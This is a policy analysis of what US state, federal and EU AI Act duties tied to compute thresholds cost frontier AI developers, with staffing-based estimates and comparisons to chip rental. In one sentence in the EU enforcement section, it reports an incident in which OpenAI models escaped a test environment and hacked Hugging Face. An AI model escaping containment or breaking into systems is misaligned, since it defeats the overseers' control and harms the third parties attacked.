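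Defenders of thresholds could accept that the rule isn't neutral. Meyers and colleagues allow exceptions for goals such as accountability, and a regulator might argue that advance warning of the largest runs is such a goal.

### Thresholds that miss capable small models

Many critics also say thresholds are pointless because they overlook small models with dangerous capabilities. Omaar says thresholds may miss high-performing models, and Cohere says regulators may focus on models above the threshold that are no riskier than those below it. Whether this criticism is compatible with the claim that thresholds steer research depends on how much compute still matters.

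If compute hardly mattered, a small training run would be just as good as a large one and far cheaper. Developers would already choose small runs, so a threshold could not steer them away from large ones. At the other extreme, if nothing could replace compute, thresholds would cover the right models and no developer would give up a large run over a modest burden.

A compute threshold can both select the wrong models and steer developers away from large training runs, but only under certain conditions. A large run must add enough capability that developers would choose it if there were no law, and other methods must come close enough that the legal burden could change their choice. Critics who say that compute has nothing to do with capability therefore can't also make the steering argument, although they may still be right that the threshold selects the wrong models.

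If a developer shrank a capable model to avoid the duties, the threshold has changed research and has become less useful to the regulator as a result. Cohere's examples are small because their developers wanted models that were cheap to run, so they show only that the threshold doesn't cover some capable models. They date from July 2024 or earlier, more than a year before the EU's duties applied, and the American threshold at the time was ten times higher than the EU's.

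Heim and Koessler's claim that avoiding the thresholds does little harm is weakest when a developer can recover most of the lost capability by other means. The regulator would then miss a model almost as powerful as the one it wanted to examine.

Sacks's own estimate of how far leading models exceed the cutoff counts against critics' claim that compute has stopped mattering. The laboratories that build those models know about distillation, better data and inference scaling, and still think the compute is worth buying.

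## What US reporting and transparency laws cost a developer

The best starting point for estimating the burden of these duties is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, though it never took effect. The rule would have required developers to provide information and very little else, and the department estimated how many hours this would take them. State laws require more, as would the federal bills of 2026, and estimates of their burden are much rougher.

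### Four emails a year

The proposed rule *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to email the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter in which it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The email due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October.

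The Bureau would then have sent questions about the training and its protection against attack, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests. It could also have asked about anything else relevant to safety or national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

After reporting a large training run, a company with nothing further to report would have had to email the Bureau in each of the next seven quarters to confirm this, even if it had left the business.

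Like the executive order, the rule required developers to report test results but not to run any tests, so complying would not have altered the model. Developers' answers would also have stayed confidential under the Defense Production Act, the Bureau's legal basis for demanding them. That removes much of the worry about rivals and opposing lawyers reading the answers, though officials would still have learned from them.

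### What 5,000 hours comes to

The Bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of full-time work for one person.

The cost estimates are based on an assumed $150 per hour of staff time, or about $300,000 a year for a full-time employee, including overheads. The last column below compares them with the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run.

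| Companies reporting | Hours each per year | Cost each at $150 an hour | Share of a $70 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $50,000 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1,000 | $150,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5,000 | $750,000 | 1.1% |

The estimate is somewhat doubtful because it is a round number with no breakdown, and the Bureau applied it to a group that might have contained no companies. It also leaves out the work behind the answers, such as testing the model and securing its parameters. But the estimate has some basis, because the Bureau had already seen how companies answered similar questions in a mandatory survey it sent to developers in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls that survey a pilot.

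The Bureau's estimate would have to be far too low for reporting costs to matter. For reporting to cost 5% of the chip rental, or $3.5 million, each of the 15 companies would have to spend 70 times what the estimate implies. Hiring outside lawyers at $600 an hour would raise a company's bill to only $200,000.

Shrinking a training run would not always have avoided the duty either, because the proposal also covered large computing clusters, whatever the size of the models trained on them. Anyone acquiring a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines would have had to report it. That peak takes a little over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at half its peak, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 23 days.

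A company with 50,000 H100s would have fallen below the cluster threshold but could still have passed 10^26 operations in about 47 days. It could have avoided the reporting duty by trimming the run, or it might have split the training, because the limit applied to a single run and the text had no rule for adding runs together. A main run of 8 × 10^25 operations followed by 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would arguably have stayed outside the rule. But either change would have spared the company only some emails and a questionnaire.

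### After the executive order

The Bureau wrote the rule to carry out Executive Order 14110, and public comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump's administration rescinded the order in its first week, before the Bureau issued a final rule. In FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*, David Sacks celebrated the rescission and called the 100-page order "unnecessary burdensome regulation". The order covered far more than reporting, so his complaint is not evidence that the 5,000-hour estimate was too low.

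The Defense Production Act is still law, and a later president could use it to ask for the same information. For now, the federal government relies on requests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026). The following month, thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described the testing framework the White House was circulating as mandatory in practice.

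A request of this kind could cost a company more than the 2024 rule would have. For a new model that would earn $1 million a day, a full 30-day delay would postpone $30 million of revenue. A company that would spend that month on its own testing anyway would lose nothing.

### California's two tiers

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish documents, while the Commerce rule asked them to answer questions privately. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so splitting training into stages doesn't help a developer stay under it.

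Every developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

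The heavier duties apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must also:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days
- summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports
- send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
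- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns

The risks in question are killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by these large developers.

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company largely decides what the framework contains. A company that promises elaborate tests before every release has to carry them out. Companies therefore have a reason to write modest frameworks, and little reason to change a training run because of them.

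A company that already tests its models and publishes the results might need one extra person to adapt the documents, run the incident procedure and prepare the quarterly summaries. At the same $150 an hour, that person would cost $300,000 a year. A large company starting with nothing might need eight people, or $2.4 million a year. A smaller developer that owes only the transparency report and incident reports might need one person working half-time, or $150,000 a year. These staffing levels are assumptions, and a lawyer or an evaluator could reasonably argue for others.

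Even the $2.4 million case is 3.4% of the chip rental for one 10^26 run. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of this information, which suggests that the largest ones' costs are nearer the bottom of the range.

The fines add little to the cost of these laws. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can face it. Fines for repeated violations would add up, and a lawsuit by the state would hurt a company's reputation, but a developer wouldn't give up a $70 million training run to avoid the risk of a $1 million fine.

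### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was much harsher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. It now combines the 10^26 threshold with a $500 million revenue test, and the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

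For a company that already complies in California, the main difference in New York is the shorter deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours where California usually allows 15 days. The company has to notice an incident, decide whether it must be reported and write it up in that time, so it needs people on call who can make that decision. It must also register with the state and deal with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It can mostly use the same frameworks and model reports in both states. One additional employee, at $300,000 a year, seems a fair allowance for the remaining work.

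Illinois's SB 315 costs more because it requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The company has to pay auditors to examine its records and question its staff, and its own employees have to spend time on the audit. Five auditors working for three months would put in about 2,500 hours, which comes to $1 million at $400 an hour. Another 1,000 hours of the company's own staff time would add $150,000. The total of $1.15 million is about 1.6% of the chip rental for a 10^26 run, but the company would pay it every year, whether or not it trains a new model.

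The price of an audit also depends on who may act as auditor and how much they may see. Checking whether a company has followed its published framework requires documents and interviews. Repeating the company's tests requires access to the model, chips to run it on and specialists who are in short supply. The second kind of audit could cost several times as much and would expose more trade secrets.

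Neither kind of audit requires a company to wait for approval before training or releasing a model. An audit that found a problem could still change how the company works, but the company would have the same problem to fix in a model trained with half the compute.

### How a revenue test changes the incentive

A revenue test alongside a compute threshold exempts low-revenue developers from duties that would take up a large share of their budgets. Under SB 53, a startup with $80 million of revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP must publish the transparency report and file the incident reports, but it doesn't have to produce the framework or the quarterly summaries, and it isn't exposed to the $1 million fines.

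A small firm that would struggle with the expensive duties has little reason to shrink its training run, because those duties don't apply to it. A company with revenue above $500 million could avoid them by staying under 10^26 operations, but they cost it less than half a percent of revenue even on the $2.4 million estimate. There may be no firm that is both heavily burdened and close enough to the threshold to avoid the duties by shrinking its run.

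The revenue test creates a second sudden jump in duties, at $500 million. A company is unlikely to turn away customers to stay under that amount. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

A revenue threshold gives lawmakers less certainty before training starts than a compute threshold does, because revenue depends on how well products sell. SB 53 addresses this by using revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company knows its status when the year begins. A fast-growing startup may still plan a training run while exempt and release the model after losing the exemption.

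The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, handled timing worse. It would require companies to be able to shut down access to a model in an emergency. thezvi pointed out that the bill, as written, tested a model's revenue retroactively, so every new model would be exempt on the day of its release.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models without revenue, and so could a company that gives its models away. To cover the first case, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for legislators published in June, adds spending as an alternative test. Its rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation,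 or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending and revenue figures in that proposal almost entirely determine which companies it covers. At Heim and Koessler's price, the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million, or 0.7% of a $1 billion research budget, so almost any company that spends that much on research will train a model above 10^25. To escape the rules through the compute threshold, it would have to keep all its models below that size.

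Sacks's complaint that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley therefore holds only if lawmakers drop the money test or startups outgrow it. Startups could outgrow it, because Anthropic's proposal would adjust the $500 million for inflation but not for growth in the AI industry. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year and could presumably raise them.

### The federal proposals of 2026

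Anthropic's framework would require more than any of the state laws now in force. A covered developer would publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had complied, with fines for material misstatements. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and tests, whenever it released a model that was materially more capable in one of the listed areas of risk. It would report serious incidents within 15 days.

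Starting six months after enactment, the developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with access to its best models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish its view of the risk and could criticise the developer freely, but it couldn't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The developer could also redact trade secrets from its own public reports. These limits reduce the harm from disclosure, which may be a greater burden than staff costs for a leading laboratory.

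Security is probably the most expensive item. Anthropic wants developers to protect parameters, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and insiders, with stronger protection where a theft would have worse consequences. The framework specifies no budget or technical standard. Defending a model against a foreign intelligence service could cost far more than all the framework's reports and evaluations combined, though a leading laboratory has strong reasons to do much of this work anyway.

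The size of the next training run would change little of this. The duties apply to the developer, so a company that already has one model above 10^25 FLOP stays covered even if its next one is smaller. The system card requirement depends on whether a model is more capable or has weaker safeguards than earlier ones, so a company couldn't avoid it by reaching the same capability with less compute.

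The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in October is weaker than its framework in places. Evaluators would have to register but would not have to meet a government standard, though they would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports a warning from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI that auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Safety advocates see this as a defect, but it could also make the audit one of the cheaper duties in the bill.

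The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require evaluators to meet standards and obtain licences. In an early summary, written before he had read the whole bill, thezvi called it a federal version of the SB 53 and RAISE approach, with published safety frameworks and reports on models, internal use and incidents. He said the full licensing scheme applied only above very large revenue and spending thresholds, and that the bill did not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level.

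The FRONTIER Act's cost is harder to predict than that of Anthropic's bill, for two reasons. First, officials could add to the duties later without a new law. Bullock, quoted by thezvi, thought the Act's power to make further rules was very strong, while Anthropic's draft had almost none. Opponents also worry that officials could move the thresholds. Second, the Act includes an emergency power to shut models down, so a developer would have to allow for a small chance of losing a large amount of revenue, which an estimate based on staff hours would leave out.

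A threshold has limited influence on that last risk, because the government would use a shutdown power against a model that seemed dangerous, and a smaller model can be dangerous too. The government can also shut down models by other means, as it did in June when export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline. A developer that used less training compute to avoid a shutdown power would still be exposed to those other means.

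Hashim notes that both bills would override the parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 that govern the most advanced AI. This could lower developers' costs, because one set of federal documents would replace several state ones. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that Anthropic's draft was weaker than existing state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. If he is right, the draft's reporting duties could be lighter than those a large developer already has in California.

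After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was not precise enough and would change. On 30 November, Amodei outlined five rules that would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report on a Greek news site. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. He also wants a power to halt models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, which would come close to premarket approval for the models affected.

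None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a separate bill. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that relays Reuters on this point, reports that the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. The Business Times reported that the measures Amodei hoped to see in the year-end defence bill concerned exports. Those measures would not add duties at a compute threshold.

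Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what any AI legislation will look like and that the states may move faster. Democrats' plans range from testing by independent experts, which Trahan favours, to a federal agency with power to inspect laboratories and block releases, which Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan promised in his campaign. A developer planning a training run for late 2027 can estimate the cost of complying with SB 53 fairly well, but it can't yet make a useful estimate for federal law.

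The table gives yearly costs for one developer, using the staffing assumptions above. Only the first row rests on an official count of hours.

| Law or proposal | Rung on the ladder | Estimated cost per year | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule of 2024, never final | Notification | $50,000 if 15 companies report | Fair: official hours without a breakdown, assumed wage |
| SB 53, revenue of $500 million or less | Public disclosure and incident reports | $150,000 | Rough: assumed staffing |
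| SB 53, revenue above $500 million | Public disclosure and incident reports, with a duty to follow the company's own framework | $300,000 to $2.4 million | Rough: depends on what the company already does |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, with faster incident reports | $300,000 on top of California | Rough: assumed staffing |
| SB 315, audits from 2028 | Independent audit | $1.15 million for the audit | Weak: assumed size and price of the audit |
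| FRONTIER Act, not passed | Disclosure, licensed evaluators, emergency shutdown | $1.5 million to $3.6 million, plus the risk of a shutdown | Very weak: later rules could change the duties |
| Anthropic's framework, a proposal | Disclosure, independent evaluators, security | Similar, plus security spending | Very weak: the security duty has no fixed standard |

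## What the EU's systemic-risk obligations cost a developer

Under the 2024 Commerce rule, a developer that reported a large training run would have had to answer a government questionnaire. The notice required by Article 52 of the EU's AI Act is just as short, but a provider that has to send one also comes under Article 55, which requires it to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

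One detailed estimate from 2023 puts the cost of such duties at 0.42% of the investment in a 10^25 FLOP model. The estimate was based on a draft of the law and assumes that the developer buys its own chips. The percentage is far larger for a small company that rents them.

### Giving notice and contesting the presumption

An engineer and a lawyer could probably finish the notice within a week. Not filing it is riskier, because the Commission can still classify the model as carrying systemic risk and fine the provider for the omission.

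A provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, and a developer just over the threshold has some reason to try. The Commission writes in its guidelines that it expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise over time, and that it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If Sacks is right that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 used about 1% of their compute and will probably score lower on benchmarks.

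The provider bears the burden of proof, however. The Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the processing of its training data, details that many companies keep secret. The notice is due before the main training run, so some of the evidence will be forecasts, which the guidelines allow. A provider can't make its case by pointing to good safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of meeting Article 55.

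If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the Article 55 duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and hear the provider's reply. The guidelines set no deadline, so a developer has to plan for some months of full compliance.

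Two people working on the case for two months would cost $100,000, assuming $300,000 a year per employee, as in the estimates for American laws. That is little compared with the millions that the duties could cost, and a developer that thinks it will probably succeed has less reason to shrink its training run. But there seems to be no public record of how the Commission has ruled on such arguments, so the chance of success is hard to estimate.

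### What a developer below 10^25 owes anyway

A provider that stops training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP must still produce the documentation, copyright policy and training summary required for every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists a duty to inform businesses that build on the model. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there too.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers who follow it fill in a standard form covering the model's design, data and energy use, keep it for ten years, and normally answer requests from businesses using the model within 14 days. Their web crawlers must respect sites that opt out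 of crawling and may not bypass paywalls.

One full-time employee could probably handle this at a company with orderly records. The developer pays for this work whether or not its model crosses 10^25 FLOP, so it isn't part of the cost of crossing the threshold.

Crossing the threshold adds slightly more duties for a provider that releases its model under a truly free licence than for a company that sells access to its model. The open provider needs neither the technical documentation nor the representative while its model is below the threshold. Once the model crosses it, the provider loses those exemptions and takes on the Article 55 duties as well.

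### From Article 55 to a list of tasks

Article 55 states its four duties in general terms. The ten commitments in the Code's Safety and Security chapter describe what those duties could mean in practice, from encryption to executives' job descriptions.

A provider may comply without following the Code, but must then explain its methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by a London law firm, says that the codes seem to go beyond the Act in many areas and that signing one is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Following the Code may therefore cost more than meeting the legal minimum, though nobody yet knows what that minimum is.

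For a company that starts with little, security is probably the most expensive item. The Code asks a provider to:

- record every device that holds the model's parameters and encrypt all copies
- shield the parameters even while chips are processing them
- check the backgrounds of staff with access to sensitive systems
- hire outside reviewers if its own staff can't check the defences
- test its networks and buildings by attacking them

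A company with ordinary commercial security would need several specialists and some new equipment to do all this. But the commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Many developers' first models just above 10^25 FLOP may qualify for this exemption, which would spare them the Code's largest expense. They would still have the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 and their own interest in keeping their work from competitors.

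Developers must also evaluate their models. The Code singles out four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers need relevant expertise, access to versions of the model without its safeguards, enough compute, and at least 20 business days for most tasks. They must try to bring out everything the model can do, as a determined criminal would, and try to break its safeguards.

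Independent evaluators then do their own tests, unless the provider can't find a suitable one after a serious search. The Code suggests a 20-day public call for this search.

Testing can also delay a release. Suppose a developer expects $20 million of revenue in the model's first year, or about $55,000 a day. If it can't begin the 20 business days of tests until the model is finished, it postpones about $1.5 million of revenue. It would permanently lose only part of that, and it can do some of the testing on early versions of the model during training.

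Safety mitigations take less staff time, but they affect the model more directly than anything else in the Code. They include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and releasing the model in stages. A provider must also decide whether the risks are acceptable before it continues development or releases the model. The provider writes the criteria itself, so this requirement is weaker than premarket approval, but if the model doesn't meet them, the provider must add safeguards, limit the model's use or withhold it.

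After release, the provider watches for misuse and lets outside researchers examine the model free of charge. The provider has two days to report that the model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends an update every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A small company would struggle to meet the two-day deadline unless someone is always on call.

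The paperwork starts with a safety framework, due within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. This shouldn't delay a developer that notifies the Commission before training, since it can write the framework while the model trains. The developer also sends the AI Office a model report by the time of release.

That report must outline the techniques and resources the provider plans to use in developing models over the next six months. The AI Office receives it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, and the public gets at most a summary. A developer that guards its research plans may dislike disclosing them to the AI Office more than the work of writing the report.

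METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, should reduce the work of drafting a framework. It draws on both the Code and California's SB 53, so a company could use it as the basis for its frameworks in both jurisdictions.

Finally, the Code calls for named people to oversee, own, monitor and check the management of risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for assigning them. A large company can give these roles to existing committees and auditors. A firm of forty people has few executives to assign, but the Code lets smaller companies replace the oversight committee with one person and put less detail in their reports.

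### Pricing the list

The table gives rough costs for the first year after a developer's first model passes 10^25 FLOP. One column is for a company that already tests its models for dangerous skills and employs security staff, and the other is for a company that does little of either. Staff cost $300,000 a year each, and all the staffing levels are assumptions.

| Task | Teams already in place | Starting from little | Assumptions |
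|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $0.3 million | $2.3 million | One extra person, or six people and $0.5 million of equipment and tests |
| Internal evaluation | $0.6 million | $2.1 million | Five people for four months, or six people all year, plus chips |
| Safety mitigations | $0.3 million | $0.9 million | One person or three |
| Monitoring and incident reports | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | One person or two |
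| Framework, reports and governance | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | One person or two |
| External evaluation | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Two experts for 20 days on each of the four risks, at $3,000 a day |
| **Total** | **$2.3 million** | **$7.0 million** | |

Only the rough size of the totals is reliable, because a security engineer could easily defend different numbers. The totals exclude any release delay and any fines.

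The Code's exemptions could make both totals much smaller. A model weaker than a freely downloadable one is exempt from the security commitment. External evaluation is not required if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and presents no materially different dangers. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code came out, and the provider must know it thoroughly. A new developer may have no such model of its own, but might be able to use an older open model.

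Without those two items, the totals fall to $1.5 million and $4.2 million. The developer would also save on internal testing. These exemptions depend on what a model can do, so a developer that cuts its compute won't qualify if the smaller model is just as capable.

### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, gave a much lower figure in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 as negotiators were finishing the law. It put compliance costs at 1.34% of total investment for a model at 10^24 FLOP, 0.42% at 10^25 and 0.07% at 10^26. At 10^25 FLOP, that is about €981,000 on an investment of €234 million.

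| Item at 10^25 FLOP | Cost | How The Future Society calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €483,000 | Five extra staff for four months, on San Francisco salaries |
| External evaluation | €138,000 | About €92,000 per evaluation, with a 50% chance of needing a second |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | A flat sum, mostly from the Commission's 2021 study of "high-risk" AI systems |

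The percentages fall as models grow because these costs barely rise with compute. The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the internal evaluation by a third and raise chip costs tenfold. That assumption explains most of the pattern. It is sensible, because testers don't need ten times as long to examine a model with ten times the compute.

The estimate covers the duties in Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which differ from those in force. Article 28b required risk management, independent experts and a quality management system. The Future Society called this version an upper bound because it was the strictest text then under negotiation. But the estimate leaves out some requirements of the final Act and its Code, including incident reports within days, long-term monitoring and detailed security measures.

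The estimate also leaves out the cost of the chips that evaluators use. It assumes that outside experts work for only ten days per evaluation, whereas the Code gives evaluators at least 20 business days for most tasks. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, external evaluation alone costs over three times as much as The Future Society allowed.

It adds a five-person evaluation team to the testing operation that it says all the affected companies already had. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, when it counted six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It fits poorly for a startup whose first large model passes 10^25 in 2027, because the startup would have to pay for a testing operation as well as the five extra people.

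The Future Society also had a position to defend. It used the result to recommend stricter binding rules for models from 10^24 FLOP, which it said would not hinder innovation. As an advocate of heavier duties, it had a reason to find them cheap, much as Sacks has a reason to find them expensive. But the calculations are published in the document, and several of the assumptions raise the estimated cost. The Future Society used salaries that it put at two to three times European levels, and assumed that half of all models at 10^25 would fail their first external evaluation. A European company paying local salaries could do the same work for considerably less.

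The €360,000 includes the cost of technical documentation, which providers below the 10^25 FLOP threshold must also keep. The Future Society took that cost, estimated at €20,000 to €30,000, from the Commission's study, so excluding it lowers the total only slightly.

Companies that have signed the Code don't seem to have published what it costs them, though they are in the best position to know. The Future Society's calculations are therefore still useful, even if the law has changed since.

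### Renting the chips

Hardware makes up 82% of the €234 million in The Future Society's denominator. The Future Society estimated that OpenAI needed about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4, at $12,500 each, and scaled that cost down to 10^25 FLOP. It then added networking equipment, a year of staff costs and electricity.

The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as a cost of training one model, ignoring what they would be worth afterwards. It reasoned that cloud companies often had no cluster big enough for the largest training runs, so developers had to buy their own chips, and raising the money was the main obstacle. But a chip that lasts four years and spends 23 days on a training run spends less than 2% of its life on that run. The owner can also use it to train other models or serve customers. Charging its full price to one model makes almost any compliance bill look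 tiny by comparison.

Heim and Koessler's $7 million for renting the chips is a better denominator for a developer near 10^25 today, but it is too low because such a developer also has to pay for staff and experiments. The table below therefore adds a middle case, a company with 40 staff that spends $12 million on salaries, $7 million on the final run and $7 million on earlier experiments. The table converts The Future Society's €981,000 to about $1.06 million at the exchange rate used in that document.

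| Compared with | The Future Society's cost ($1.06 million) | Teams already in place ($2.3 million) | Starting from little ($7.0 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment including purchased hardware ($253 million) | 0.42% | 0.9% | 3% |
| One year at the 40-person company ($26 million) | 4% | 9% | 27% |
| Rent for the final run ($7 million) | 15% | 33% | 100% |

Changing the denominator affects The Future Society's cost estimate more than changing the law does, raising it from 0.42% to 15% without any new duty. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI would still hardly notice any of the totals in the top row of the table, but a 40-person company that starts with little in place could spend as much on compliance as on renting chips for the model.

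The last column describes an extreme case. A company whose model benefits from the exemptions would spend $4.2 million or less, and some of the work would make its model safer or more attractive to business customers. A company that successfully contests the classification would spend less still. But even $1.5 million is 21% of the cost of renting compute for the final training run.

### Fines and information requests

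A developer will spend less on compliance if it doesn't expect anyone to check. Enforcement began only in August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending companies formal requests for information. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than 30 firms in total received requests, which covered safety and copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30, which had failed to publish summaries of their training content or to take part in informal talks with the AI Office. By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from companies,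 including Chinese ones, and hadn't announced any breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

A company would have received many of these questions whatever its compute, because the copyright duties also apply below 10^25. The threshold added questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, though his law firm represents providers and has an interest in clients taking the requests seriously. Answering would cost about $50,000 if it took as long as the Commerce Department expected its own questionnaire to take.

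Ignoring a request is itself an offence, as Stan reports. The maximum fine is at least €15 million for a provider of any size, so it threatens a small company much more than the American fines do. A firm with €20 million of turnover could in theory lose nine months' revenue. If it saw a 1% chance a year of the maximum fine, its expected cost would be €150,000 a year. The same maximum applies to providers of models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, though they have fewer duties to breach. A company that earns most of its money in the EU would lose more from a ban on selling there than from the fine.

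A firm just over the threshold probably has less to fear than this suggests. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If it does, smaller providers will get little attention unless something goes wrong.

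*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. It also cites a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. This left enforcement unclear for a serious incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face.

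The exemption affects developers' costs because it limits what the Commission can enforce during training. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main training run and expects providers to manage its risks from then on. A developer that follows the guidelines pays for security and risk assessment before it earns anything from the model. A developer that relies on the exemption could postpone some of that spending until release, but might have to defend its reading of the law.

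### The review of the 10^25 line

The burden of crossing the 10^25 threshold matters less if the threshold is about to change. The Commission can raise it, or add other measures of capability, through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole text. The Commission says it must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

As of April, the Commission had not committed to updating the compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Tens of models were due to pass the threshold in the following months. In September, Slaughter and May still described a change as something the Commission might need to explore "with some urgency".

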